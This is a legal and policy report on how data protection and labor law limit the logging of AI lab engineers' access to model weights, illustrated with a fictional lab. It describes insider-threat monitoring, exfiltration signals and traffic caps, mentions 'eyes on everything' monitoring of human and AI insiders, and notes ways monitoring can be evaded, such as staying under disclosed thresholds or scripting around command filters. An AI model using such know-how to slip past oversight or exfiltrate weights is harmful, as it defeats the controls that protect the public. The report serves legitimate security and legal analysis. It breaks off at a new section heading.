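# Privacy and labor law limits on detailed logging of AI lab employees' activity

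## What weight-access logs record about employees

Companies that develop large AI models log who opens the files containing the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies these files can run the model elsewhere, so security teams use the logs to spot theft. Outside reviewers increasingly want to see the logs too, as evidence that a developer protects its models as it claims to. Because the logs also describe identifiable people at work, data protection and labor law limit what a developer may record, how long it may keep the records and who may see them. These limits differ considerably between countries.

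### Why labs keep the logs

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security rules the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. The concern is that a thief could run stolen weights on outside machines, beyond the company's monitoring and safeguards. An employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Security events go to a central log, which software searches for suspicious activity. The company also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. Because weights are very large files, a low enough limit makes copying them slow and gives the security team time to notice.

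OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly lists encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-party approval and "detailed logging" for unreleased models. OpenAI also monitors internally for anomalous activity as an early sign of insider risk. "Detailed logging" could mean anything from a list of opened files to a full recording of the screen.

The UK's National Protective Security Authority once defined an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security and AI, reports that the authority changed the definition in 2023 to cover anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Weight-access logs cover insiders in this broader sense, whether or not a lab adopts the definition. Nobody knows in advance which engineer will steal something,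 so the system records all of them. Most of the legal difficulty arises because nearly every entry concerns someone who has done nothing wrong.

Anthropic defined a "basic" insider as someone without any access to systems that process weights, and a "sophisticated" insider as someone who has standing access or can request temporary access. Its 2025 security standard covered only basic insiders, but everyone who can legitimately appear in a weight-access log is a sophisticated insider under these definitions.

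Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers across the industry should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest access could not do much to bring about a catastrophe. This would probably require controls or monitoring that apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic has set itself a target of 1 January 2027 for moving toward what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central records of all critical AI development and uses AI systems to search them for concerning behavior by insiders, human or AI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists steps already taken, including reducing the number of accounts with standing access to weights and expanding "host-level observability", the recording of activity on the machines themselves.

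European policy goes in the same direction, but not as far. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, commits its signatories to keep a registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, to raise an alert when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and to check at least every six months who still needs access. Signatories also install threat-detection tools on all networks and devices. On devices, these tools commonly record which programs start and what they connect to. The code's security appendix does not mention session recording or keystroke capture. A lab that wants to use either will have to justify it on other grounds under the proportionality test, which requires a measure to be the mildest one that works.

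### Why outside reviewers ask for them

Labs' public promises about weight security are hard to check from the outside. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% for measurable security thresholds. The developer had promised controls that would make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state actors but gave no figure. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has since required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's framework covers the protection of weights. This gives outsiders a public claim to test, but they cannot tell from the published text whether staff follow the framework.

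A reviewer can use weight-access logs to check whether a second person approved each read, whether anyone kept access after changing jobs, and whether the amount of data that left a system fits the work people were doing. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes the pattern to look for when an insider tries to steal the weights, which is a download far larger than routine use would need, followed by a comparable jump in traffic to storage outside the company. Neither event proves much alone, because an engineer may have a good reason to load a whole model and a large upload may be a backup.

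A reviewer also needs to know whether the log is complete. In August 2026 The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described a setting, meant only for internal use, that had switched off safety filters on traffic from roughly 50,000 outside workers for eleven months. The setting had also switched off logging. The missing records were of conversations with a model rather than access to weights, but a reviewer who had read only the policy would have missed such a gap in either kind of log. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers disclose how they monitor internal access, whether they log all interactions with a model and whether they search those logs for anomalies.

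The law may eventually require more. In a non-binding proposal for federal-style rules on large developers, Anthropic (2026) put unauthorised exfiltration of weights first among the "critical safety incidents". Anthropic has also begun to embed independent evaluators who get deeper access to internal information. This report returns to the legal side of that arrangement when it discusses reviewers who want to see names.

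### Where the engineers work

Weight-access logs raise questions under European law when employees with access work in Europe, and the large labs have expanded there. In November 2025, Anthropic announced offices in Munich and Paris, in addition to those in London, Dublin and Zurich. OpenAI has announced offices in the same five cities. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and research staff in Paris and Zurich.

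An office address is weak evidence that employees with weight access work there, since the office may house only salespeople or engineers who never touch weights. A registered company is even weaker evidence. For example, OpenAI names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its most capable models in the EU, which shows who is responsible for them under the EU code but does not show where the engineers work.

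Larkfield is a fictional lab used here to illustrate the rules. Forty of its engineers can read the weights of its main model: 12 in Munich, 10 in London and 18 in San Francisco. The Munich engineers work for a German subsidiary and the London engineers for a British one. All logs from the three offices go to servers in California. The model fills 40 files of 48.2 gigabytes each, or about 1.9 terabytes. If Larkfield capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need a little over two days to copy the whole model out.

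### Four levels of recording

Larkfield could record its engineers' work at four levels, each more intrusive than the last. The invented entries below follow one Munich engineer through a Tuesday evening.

The mildest is an **access event log**, a record of who opened which weight file, when, from where and how much data moved.

`2026-11-17 21:42:08 | user u-2291 | laptop LT-0417 | Munich | READ shard-031 | 48.2 GB | reason: "eval rerun" | approved by u-1130`

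This log line already gives a security team most of what it needs to protect the weights. It shows that the engineer read one of the forty files, with approval and for a stated reason. By combining such lines, the team can tell whether one account has gradually read all forty.

A single log entry shows only that an employee was working at a particular time, such as 9:45 p.m., but a month of entries shows much more. An engineer who reads weight files thirty times a day leaves about 600 entries in twenty working days, enough to reconstruct when the day starts and ends and how long lunch takes. Two free hours every second Thursday might be a medical appointment. Six weeks without entries followed by half-days looks like a return from illness. An engineer who opens the weights twice a week leaves almost no such trace, so the same log reveals far more about some colleagues than others. In *Data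 protection and monitoring workers*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of an employer that takes automatic webcam pictures to check whether remote staff start on time. The ICO concludes that checking log-on times would serve the same purpose less intrusively. That is a fair comparison, but it also confirms that log-on times work well as an attendance record.

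A **command log** records the commands that a person or program ran on a system.

`2026-11-17 21:44:51 | u-2291 | host trn-07 | cp /weights/shard-031 /scratch/u-2291/cv_2026/`

The second log does improve security here. The first recorded a read, which may mean that a test program loaded the file into memory, as the stated reason suggested. The second shows that the engineer copied the file to a personal folder. Permission to read weights is separate from permission to move them, and an access event log alone is often not enough to tell which an employee did.

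The folder's name also suggests that the engineer is updating a CV. Commands contain a lot of free text like this, including file names, notes, search terms and occasionally a password typed in the wrong place. They also show how quickly a person works and how often a command fails. A manager could easily use that to measure performance, which nobody intended when the security team turned on the log. Command logs also misattribute activity. If an AI agent runs overnight under the engineer's account, the log will record its commands under u-2291, as if the engineer had typed them.

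A **session recording** is a replayable record of everything shown and typed during one connection to a protected system.

`session 88213 | u-2291 | 21:40:02 to 22:31:47 | frame at 22:05:16: chat window, "Re: works council, your complaint about overtime"`

An investigator can replay a recording of the engineer's session to see what happened inside a program, which a command log usually doesn't show. For example, the recording can show which part of a file the engineer opened in an editor, or what a script printed before someone deleted it. If the engineer claims to have copied the file by accident, the recording may show whether that is true.

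What the recording captures about the engineer depends on how Larkfield has set up the connection. If the engineer sees only a text window, the recording contains little besides work. If the protected system is a complete remote desktop with a browser and company chat, the recording contains whatever the engineer had open, in this case a message from the works council, the elected body that represents employees to the employer. It then also captures the words of whoever wrote the message, who may have no access to weights.

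A **keystroke log** records every key pressed on a device, whatever program is in use.

`2026-11-17 22:12:40 | LT-0417 | window: private webmail | "can we move thursdays scan, the new tablets make me" [21 x backspace]`

A keystroke log keeps deleted text. If an engineer writes to a doctor about a scan and a side effect, then deletes the mention of the side effect before sending the message, the employer still has a record of both. The log also captures private passwords and, in some setups, typing rhythm, which can help identify the typist.

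Keystroke logs are surprisingly poor evidence about weights. They record what an employee types but not what the system returns, so they don't show how much data moved. They may also capture little of a theft, since a thief can start a prepared script with a few keystrokes or instruct an AI agent in one sentence. Keystroke capture can still help in investigating a particular suspect, for example by recording a message to an accomplice. For the reviewer's usual question of who reached the weights, the first level of logging provides better evidence than the fourth.

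The ICO draws a similar distinction with two examples about banks. A bank that checks every transaction its workers make needs only a lawful basis, but one that monitors all email needs an additional legal condition, because the monitoring could pick up messages to union representatives or occupational health staff. Larkfield's access event log resembles the first bank's monitoring. Its keystroke log goes further than the second bank's, because it also captures private mail.

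### When a log entry is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The UK's amended version, the UK GDPR, uses the same basic definition. A log entry without a name is still personal data if someone could trace it to a person by means reasonably likely to be used. The regulation expressly lists identification numbers and online identifiers as ways to identify a person.

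Larkfield can identify the employee in a few seconds, because its staff directory links u-2291 to a name and its equipment list links LT-0417 to the same name. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a visitor's changing internet address could be personal data for a website operator, because the operator had legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's help. Identification is easier for an employer, which needs no outside help. In *Worten* (2013), the same court held that a record of when employees start work, stop and take breaks is personal data. An access event log amounts to such a record once it has enough lines.

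The 21:42 entry concerns two people because the approval rule puts u-1130 on the same line. Pseudonymisation replaces such IDs with codes that can be traced back only with separately held information. This lowers the risk to both people, but the entries remain personal data for Larkfield as long as it holds that information. A daily total of data read by all forty engineers would normally not be personal data, and neither would an entry for an automated account, unless a duty roster shows who was running it.

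The GDPR gives stronger protection to special categories of personal data, which include health and trade union membership, and forbids processing them unless a specific exception applies. Larkfield does not want to collect any such data, but under the UK rules the ICO still expects an employer to identify the exception beforehand if monitoring is likely to capture such data incidentally.

The duties fall mainly on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how personal data are used. Larkfield's parent company in San Francisco chose what to log and for what purpose, so it is a controller. If the German subsidiary takes part in those decisions, the two are probably joint controllers for the 12 people in Munich. A cloud company that only stores the logs on the controller's instructions is a processor and has fewer duties. Before starting any monitoring that is likely to pose a high risk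 to people, the controller has to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that describes the risks and how it will reduce them.

A controller also needs a legal ground for each use of the data. Employers can seldom rely on consent because, as the ICO points out, workers are likely to feel they cannot refuse. The usual candidate for security logs is the "legitimate interests" ground, which allows processing that is necessary for a real interest unless the person's rights outweigh that interest.

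The GDPR covers processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the servers are. The Munich engineers' entries therefore remain under it even though everything is stored in California, and the London engineers' entries remain under the UK version. The entries of the 18 engineers in San Francisco mostly fall outside both, although they are in the same table.

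## How the GDPR tests routine logging

The GDPR doesn't ban routine logging, meaning logging that runs all the time and without any suspicion, and it doesn't list which logs an employer may keep. For each log, the controller must assess the purpose, the legal ground, the need for it, the burden on staff, what staff know about it and what the DPIA found, and must be able to prove the answers later. A good answer on one point does not make up for a bad answer on another.

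### Purpose and consent

Article 5 of the GDPR requires a specified and explicit purpose. If Larkfield wrote down only "security", that purpose would cover all four levels of recording. "Detecting and investigating unauthorised copying of weight files" is better because it is specific enough to use in the later steps to judge what may be recorded. Recording when an engineer opened a weight file serves that purpose, but recording the text of the engineer's private email almost never does.

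The purpose then needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6. Employers can seldom rely on consent, because it counts only if employees can refuse without adverse consequences. The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of the EU's national data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board replaced in 2018, set this condition in a 2017 opinion on data processing at work (WP 249). A Larkfield engineer who refused would lose access to the weights, and probably their job. Leaving a default setting unchanged doesn't count as consent either, because the law requires an active choice.

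Consent would also be a poor basis for security logging, because employees can withdraw it at any time and an engineer planning to steal something would be the most likely to do so.

Another ground covers processing that an employer needs to perform a contract, such as handling bank details to pay wages. Larkfield can employ and pay its engineers without knowing that one of them read a weight file at 21:42, so this ground is a poor fit too. The two realistic grounds left are legitimate interests and a legal obligation to keep the log.

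### Security as an interest and as a duty

An employee can object to processing based on legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f), and the employer must then show compelling grounds for continuing.

Recital 49, one of the regulation's explanatory notes, helps an employer show a legitimate interest because it recognises network and information security as one, as far as the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate". It gives preventing unauthorised access to networks as an example. The recital does not fit an AI lab perfectly, because it describes security mainly as the protection of stored or transmitted personal data, and names public authorities, emergency response teams, network operators and security firms as the ones providing it. Model weights are not personal data in any ordinary sense, although the European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that a model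 trained on personal data is not always anonymous.

This probably makes little difference. The Article 29 Working Party accepted protecting an employer's assets against leaks as a legitimate interest without relying on Recital 49, and few companies have an asset more worth protecting than a lab's weights. Larkfield's difficulty is meeting the requirement that its logging be "strictly necessary and proportionate", which applies with or without the recital.

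Article 32 creates pressure to record more, because it requires security measures appropriate to the risk to personal data. It doesn't mention logs, but an employer without them can hardly show who viewed which data. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has punished two employers partly for letting people share accounts. According to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), several people at Amazon's French warehouse company shared one account for the video surveillance software, which made it harder to trace who had viewed the images. The law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *Employee monitoring at work* (2025) describes the same fault at a French real estate company, where several people used a single administrator login to view data about employees' computer use. Both companies had also recorded too much about their workers. Larkfield's logs are personal data as well, so Larkfield needs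 an individual account for everyone who can read them and a log of who does.

If a law required weight-access logs, Larkfield could rely on a legal obligation and skip the balancing of interests. Article 32 is too general for that, at least in the CNIL's view. In March 2026 the CNIL published a recommendation on web-filtering proxies, which block certain sites and log staff browsing. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, it rejected the idea that the GDPR's general security duties oblige employers to install one. An employer has to rely on legitimate interests and document how it weighed them.

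The same reasoning probably applies to the EU's AI Act. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the infrastructure it runs on, but doesn't specify how. The Act's explicit logging rules for high-risk AI systems cover events while the system is operating, not what the provider's engineers do with its files. The EU code of practice is more specific about weight security, but it is voluntary, so a company doesn't create a legal obligation for itself by signing it.

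A 2024 regulation implementing NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires certain digital businesses, such as cloud and data centre providers, to log access to their systems where appropriate, including privileged access and administrator account activity. It is debatable whether a lab that sells access to its models over the internet counts as a cloud provider. If it does, the regulation supports Larkfield's access event log and, for administrators, its command log. The regulation doesn't require anyone to record screens or keystrokes.

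### Necessity and balance

Under WP 249, an employer should monitor in the least intrusive way possible and target a specific area of risk. The opinion was written before the GDPR fully applied and does not bind courts, but its examples are unusually detailed, and two resemble a lab's situation.

The Article 29 Working Party considered an employer that wants a device to decrypt staff web traffic, check it for malicious content and encrypt it again. Such a device can also record everything employees do online. The Working Party accepted the aim but considered monitoring every online activity disproportionate, and it expected the employer to look for less intrusive means first. If some interception proved strictly necessary, the device should block suspicious traffic without keeping a permanent log of employees' activity, or store data only when it flags an incident. The Working Party also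 suggested exempting private webmail, banking and health sites from interception, and offering staff an unmonitored connection for private use. The CNIL's 2026 recommendation includes similar exceptions for banking, healthcare and public service websites.

The other example is a tool that scans outgoing email for leaks of company data. Such a tool sometimes flags a harmless private message, and an investigator may then read it. Employees should therefore know the rules the tool uses to flag messages, and the sender should get a warning in time to cancel. Larkfield could do the same with weight files. A warning that a command is about to copy a file out of its protected folder would stop honest mistakes and leave the security team fewer alerts to investigate.

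Both examples reflect a preference for prevention over detection. An employer that can block a forbidden website should do that instead of monitoring everyone's browsing. A lab's approval rules and traffic caps work the same way. These controls reduce the need for detailed logs but don't remove it, because someone must still be able to check that they worked. An approval system also produces its own records.

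If a log passes the necessity test, the employer must still weigh it against employees' rights. The Working Party asked for limits on where monitoring takes place, which data it captures and when it runs, with sampling as an alternative to continuous recording. It warned that data about communications can be as revealing as their content. It also warned that employees who know they are being monitored may stop reporting wrongdoing, since reporting often depends on anonymity. This risk matters particularly at a company working on dangerous technology, where logging an engineer's message about an ignored safety test could discourage other engineers from raising similar concerns.

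### What the French cases decided

On 27 December 2023 the CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million, which Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Employee monitoring* (2024) put at 3% of Amazon's turnover in France. The company runs Amazon's large French warehouses, where each worker uses a hand scanner to record when they store, move and pack items. It used the scans to calculate quality, productivity and idle time for each worker, and kept the data and the statistics for 31 days.

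The CNIL objected to three indicators. One signalled an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last. The other two signalled pauses of one to ten minutes and pauses of ten minutes or more. The CNIL did not dispute that the company needed precise information to run its warehouses, but the company already had many other real-time indicators for that. Because these three also meant that a worker might have to justify any interruption, however short, the CNIL concluded that the company could not rely on legitimate interests as the legal basis for them. It also considered a month of full data on every worker excessive, since selected aggregate data, such as weekly figures, would be enough for coaching, planning and appraisal.

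Amazon maintained, as SecurityWeek reported, that it measured idle time to catch problems in the supply chain, not to control every movement. Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, reversed the findings on all three indicators and cut the fine to €15 million. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* sets out the court's reasons. The 1.25-second signal applied to one of four tasks and flagged possible handling errors, without making anyone work at a certain speed. The ten-minute signal ignored shorter pauses. The CNIL had described the remaining indicator as catching any pause of one to ten minutes, but according to the court it covered only the time just before and after scheduled breaks. The court upheld the storage finding because Amazon had not shown why it needed each indicator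 for the full 31 days.

Legal commentary from 2024 and most of 2025 therefore describes the law as stricter than it turned out to be. After the appeal, an employer has a reasonable case for recording narrowly defined events that serve a concrete operational purpose, but its case for keeping full details on every employee in case they prove useful is still weak.

The CNIL's decision of 19 December 2024 concerned a much smaller employer and more intrusive software. From September 2021 to October 2022, a real estate company tracked some employees' remote work with a program on their computers. The program recorded periods without keyboard or mouse activity, using thresholds of 3 to 15 minutes according to Lewis Silkin's *Property watch* (2025). The company could deduct pay for these periods unless the employee explained them or made up the time. The program also compared time spent on different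 websites and programs with total working time, and took screenshots at intervals that managers set case by case. On the premises, cameras continuously recorded images and sound, including during breaks, and supervisors could watch live on their phones.

The CNIL fined the company €40,000, an amount that reflected its size and finances. According to Arthur Cox, the CNIL held that the software interfered disproportionately with employees' rights, so the company could not rely on legitimate interests and had no legal basis for using it. Hogan Lovells reports that the CNIL also found that the software violated the principle of collecting no more data than necessary. The company had not informed its staff adequately and had never carried out a DPIA. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the Council of State's later ruling would make this software lawful. The Amazon indicators measured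 particular events in warehouse tasks, while a screenshot captures whatever is on the screen.

### Telling staff and assessing the risk

Article 13 of the GDPR requires an employer to tell employees what data it collects, why, on what legal basis and who will receive it. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect an employee whose employer had read his chat messages, partly because the national courts had not checked whether the company had warned him beforehand about the nature and extent of the monitoring. A line in the employment contract about "appropriate security measures" would be unlikely to give employees that warning about session recording.

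WP 249 also advises employers to publish a policy on who may open suspicious log data and for what purposes, and to review at least once a year whether the monitoring works and whether a milder method has become available. The Working Party observed that IT staff often write these policies mainly with security in mind, and it recommended involving a representative sample of employees. In some countries, the law requires a works council's agreement.

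Telling employees how monitoring works can help a thief evade it. If Larkfield tells its engineers that reading more than ten files in a day triggers an alert, a thief can avoid the alert by reading nine. The company can disclose which fields it logs, what general kinds of behavior trigger a review and who carries out the review, but keep the exact thresholds secret. A cap on outgoing traffic avoids this problem because it works just as well when the thief knows about it.

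In the DPIA under Article 35, the employer records its answers to all the earlier questions. For web-filtering proxies, the CNIL requires a DPIA if at least two of four criteria apply, as Mondaq summarises them: sensitive data, large-scale collection, vulnerable people and systematic monitoring. EU guidelines count employees as potentially vulnerable because of the employer's power over them, and an access log monitors them systematically. By the same criteria, even Larkfield's mildest log needs a DPIA. If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite all safeguards, the company must consult the data protection authority before it starts logging.

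The assessment should have a separate part on software that searches the logs. Arthur Cox points out that the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior. A tool that flags unusual downloads evaluates behavior in some sense, but it is very different from a tool that ranks engineers, and Larkfield would be wise not to let it become one.

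### Applying the test to Larkfield

The French decisions concerned warehouse workers and the staff of a real estate company, and WP 249 deals with ordinary workplaces, so applying them to engineers with access to model weights requires an analogy. The analogy is strongest where the employer records the same kinds of information, such as pauses, screens and private messages, and weakest on how serious the harm is that the employer wants to prevent.

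The access event log should pass. It contains an entry only when someone opens a weight file, and each field helps to show who reached the weights and whether they had permission. It is hard to think of a less intrusive record that would do the same job. Larkfield still has to prevent the log from being used to track attendance, especially for the engineer who generates 600 entries a month. It could restrict access to the security team, which would look at individual entries only after an alert or during a scheduled check of approvals. The Council of State's ruling does not permit Larkfield to calculate pauses between entries. Amazon could connect idle scanners with its warehouse operations, but the length of an engineer's breaks is unrelated to whether someone is copying weights.

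The command log has a good chance of passing on the servers that hold weights, because it reveals copying that the access event log misses. The case is much weaker on the engineer's laptop, where most commands have nothing to do with weights. It may be better to record all commands on the weight servers and keep them sealed until an alert or an approved investigation, much as the Working Party suggested storing traffic data only after an incident. If Larkfield recorded only commands that copy, compress or send files, a thief could avoid the log by renaming the program or putting everything in a script. Larkfield should also filter out passwords. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so AI agents need their own accounts to keep their commands from being logged as an employee's.

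Whether session recording is lawful depends mostly on what Larkfield puts on the screen. The real estate company used its screenshots to measure productivity, and they could lead to lower pay. Recording one protected connection solely to investigate theft is a milder measure. But if the connection opens a full remote desktop with chat and a browser, the recording captures much the same private material as the screenshots did, and its different purpose may not be enough to make it lawful. Larkfield could remove both programs from the protected desktop, which would also close two ways of getting weights out. Even then, it would have to explain why the command log is not enough, and possible usefulness to an investigator is a weak reason to record all 12 Munich engineers all the time.

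Routine keystroke capture almost certainly fails the GDPR's tests. WP 249 discusses employers who consider logging keystrokes and mouse movements, capturing screens or switching on webcams because remote work carries extra security risks. The Article 29 Working Party acknowledged those risks but called the processing disproportionate, and thought such an employer "very unlikely" to have a legal ground under legitimate interests. Germany's Federal Labour Court likewise ruled against an employer that had used a keylogger without concrete suspicion. Larkfield's keystroke log would also fail on necessity because the access event log is better at showing who reached the weights, so there would be no need to weigh the engineer's email about a scan.

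Meta introduced keystroke and screenshot capture in 2026, but only for staff in the US. Carolan writes in *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (2026) that EU privacy law doesn't permit this kind of surveillance, though this is a commentator's judgment and not a ruling. Meta wanted the data to train AI models. A lab protecting its weights would have a better purpose, but it would be collecting the same data.

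### Whether the danger of stolen weights changes the result

The best argument for more recording is based on the proportionality test itself, which weighs the burden on employees against the gain. The gain here could be larger than in any of these cases. Amazon wanted to avoid misplaced parcels, and the real estate company wanted to prevent idleness and petty theft. Someone who steals the weights of a highly capable model can run it without safeguards, perhaps to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and the developer can never recall the copy. A single insider is enough to carry out such a theft. The employees being recorded are few and well paid, and they chose a job that they knew to be sensitive. On this view, the benefit of lowering even a small probability of catastrophe outweighs the burden of recording a dozen engineers at work. Anthropic's "eyes on everything" target is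 based on a similar concern.

This argument would fail under a French decision from January 2013, in which the CNIL ordered an employer to stop watching its staff continuously. IAPP (2013), an association of privacy professionals, reported that the authority thought only a particular situation or specific risks to the people under watch could justify constant surveillance, not risks to third parties or property. Taken literally, this would rule out constant surveillance to protect the public from stolen weights, however dangerous the model. But the decision predates the GDPR, whose Article 6(1)(f) expressly covers the interests of third parties, and the penalty was a symbolic one euro. A court today would find it hard to ignore a serious danger to the public just because the engineers themselves were safe.

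The more convincing reply is that severity counts only once the employer has shown that the measure is necessary. However serious the theft would be, a keystroke log isn't necessary if an access event log and a traffic cap protect the weights better. Prevention also matters more because a theft can't be undone, and a recording can only show who took the weights. With Larkfield's cap of 10 megabytes a second, one weight file takes about 80 minutes to leave the network. If an alert goes off after the first file, the security team has another 52 hours to cut the connection before the last of the forty files is gone, and it can do so without seeing anyone's screen.

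This reply assumes that the milder controls work, which a lab should test. Larkfield could ask a trusted employee to try to steal a dummy file of the same size, with the cap, the approval rule and the first two logs switched on. If the employee fails, the company has little reason to record more. If the employee succeeds by a route that only a session recording would have revealed, and Larkfield cannot close that route, it has specific evidence for its DPIA that session recording is necessary.

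Session recording is most likely to be justified for administrators. Suppose two of the 12 Munich engineers can lift the traffic cap, approve their own requests and edit the logs. The milder controls would offer little protection against them. Larkfield should first try to divide these powers so that neither can act alone, and send copies of the logs to a system that neither can change. Some of the powers may have to stay together for emergency repairs. In that case, the severity of a possible theft is a strong reason for closer monitoring, and Larkfield could probably justify recording the two administrators' sessions while they are using those powers. The other ten engineers would stay on the access event and command logs.

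## When suspicion permits keystroke or covert recording

Routine keystroke capture almost certainly breaks the GDPR, but in rare cases an employer may record more once it suspects a particular person. This exception is narrow. In the leading German case, the employer lost even though it had told staff about the logging and the employee it caught had admitted part of the accusation.

### The web developer and the keylogger

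The employee had worked since 2011 as a web developer for a German IT company that did not allow private use of its systems. In April 2015 the company told its staff by email that it would log and permanently store all internet traffic and the use of its systems. According to Mondaq's *Digital Surveillance In The Workplace*, the company's stated reason was misuse of the network, such as illegal film downloads. Neumann writes in *The Federal Labour Court on data collected by keyloggers* that staff had one week to object and nobody did.

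The company then installed a program on the developer's work computer that stored every keystroke and regularly took screenshots. Hogan Lovells' *New Case Law on Restrictions for Employee Monitoring in the Workplace* reports that the recordings showed him programming and playing a spaceship game, processing orders for his father's logistics company and building a software tool for those orders. One screenshot showed about 6,000 emails concerning the father's business. The developer admitted to spending about three hours on the game over four months and at most ten minutes a day on work for his father, mostly during breaks. The company dismissed him without notice and, in case that was invalid, with notice.

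The employee won in every court. On 27 July 2017 the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, ruled in case 2 AZR 681/16 that the company could not use the keylogger data to prove its accusations. The only remaining ground, the private use he had admitted, did not justify dismissal without an earlier warning.

The court considered the keylogger about as intrusive as hidden video cameras. Middel's *Workplace surveillance in the light of employee data protection* sets out the court's reasons. The program recorded each keystroke and the time until the next one, so the employer could follow every step of the developer's work, including abandoned drafts. It could also collect passwords, card details and PINs, which the employer didn't need in order to check how the developer spent his working hours. An employee can't mark a keystroke as private the way he can a folder.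 The screenshots made the intrusion worse.

*Überwachung mittels Keylogger* (2017), a legal news report from the following day, gives the resulting rule. An employer may covertly monitor an employee with a keylogger only if concrete facts support a suspicion that this employee has committed a crime or another serious breach of duty.

### Why the email did not help

The email had mentioned internet traffic and use of the systems, but not that the company would store every key the developer pressed. According to *Evidence from long-term keylogger surveillance cannot be used in a dismissal lawsuit* (Schreiner, 2018), the email played down the extent of the surveillance. The court therefore treated the keylogger as covert, although everyone knew about some kind of logging. If Larkfield told its engineers only that it "logs activity on systems holding weights", they would expect an access event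 log and perhaps a command log, but not a keystroke log on their laptops.

The company couldn't rely on consent either, because the court did not accept silence as agreement. According to Schreiner, the judges also hinted that even real consent would not have made this surveillance lawful.

A more candid email would have removed the secrecy, but probably not the legal problem. GÖRG's *Federal Labour Court* (2017), a law firm's comment on the case, points out that permanently recording everything employees do on a computer is a serious intrusion even when they know about it, because it keeps them under constant pressure. The Article 29 Working Party's objection to keystroke logging did not depend on secrecy either. Because the case concerned covert use, the court did not have to decide whether a fully announced keylogger would be lawful, but its reasoning makes that unlikely.

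### How much suspicion is enough

The threshold for investigating is fairly low. In *Außerordentliche Kündigung* (2016), a covert surveillance case, Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) required only a "simple" initial suspicion of a crime. The suspicion must go beyond vague hints and guesses, but the employer need not already have strong proof. In *Außerordentliche Kündigung* (2017), where an employer had hired a detective, the court confirmed that a concrete suspicion of a serious breach of duty can also justify covert surveillance, even without suspicion of a crime.

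These rulings applied section 32 of the old Federal Data Protection Act, which section 26 of the current act largely repeats. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice cast doubt on a nearly identical provision in the state of Hesse, because national rules on employee data must do more than restate the GDPR. If part of section 26 no longer applies, an employer has to rely on the GDPR directly, where it faces much the same proportionality test.

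Besides suspicion, GÖRG lists three conditions that the court had developed for hidden cameras: the employer must have tried milder means without success, covert monitoring must be practically the only option left, and the intrusion must not be excessive. The web developer's employer would not have met these conditions even with a well-founded suspicion because, as Hogan Lovells explain, it could have examined the computer in his presence.

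Dismissing someone on suspicion requires considerably stronger grounds than investigating them. The suspicion must be "urgent", meaning that it is very probably true and an innocent explanation is not just as likely. A lab may therefore have enough facts to investigate an engineer but not to dismiss them. The employer must also hear the employee's side before the dismissal.

### An open search without suspicion

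That stricter standard comes from the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Ordentliche Verdachtskündigung* (2 AZR 426/18, 31 January 2019), a case the employer won. In May 2013, two internal auditors at a car manufacturer told an employee that they suspected him of leaking an audit report and that the company would examine his work laptop. He handed over the laptop and his passwords, and later identified some of the files on it as private.

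The examiners found nothing about the leak that mattered in court, but they found a spreadsheet called "Tankbelege.xls" (fuel receipts) in a folder the employee had not named as private. He had a fuel card and a company car with a 93-litre tank. In twelve months he had used the card 89 times. Fourteen of those purchases were for more than 93 litres, and 11 of the 14 fell on weekends, public holidays or days of leave. The company suspected him of filling other cars or containers at its expense. He said the tank held more than its nominal volume, but the court upheld his dismissal.

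The court accepted that the company had no suspicion based on facts when it took the laptop. It was enough that the company had a non-arbitrary reason, examined the laptop openly and made clear to him that the whole disk was involved. He was also able to name private files, and did so. FRA's *Germany/ Federal Labour Court/ 2 AZR 426/18*, a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency, adds that he consented. The judgment itself relies more on openness than on consent, which makes it more useful to employers, since an employee facing two auditors can hardly refuse consent. The company did not have to conduct the search in his presence, because it could assume that he did not object to a search of the files he had not named.

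Milder routine checks need no suspicion. Middel describes them as open measures that follow abstract criteria, single nobody out and do not put employees under severe psychological pressure. An employer that bans private browsing may store browser history for a limited time and check samples of it. A 2016 labor appeal court judgment, printed in ZBVR online (2016), allowed an employer to evaluate browser history. Web addresses and visit times are enough to check compliance with such a ban, so the employer doesn't need to see what the employee typed.

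### What the European Court of Human Rights requires

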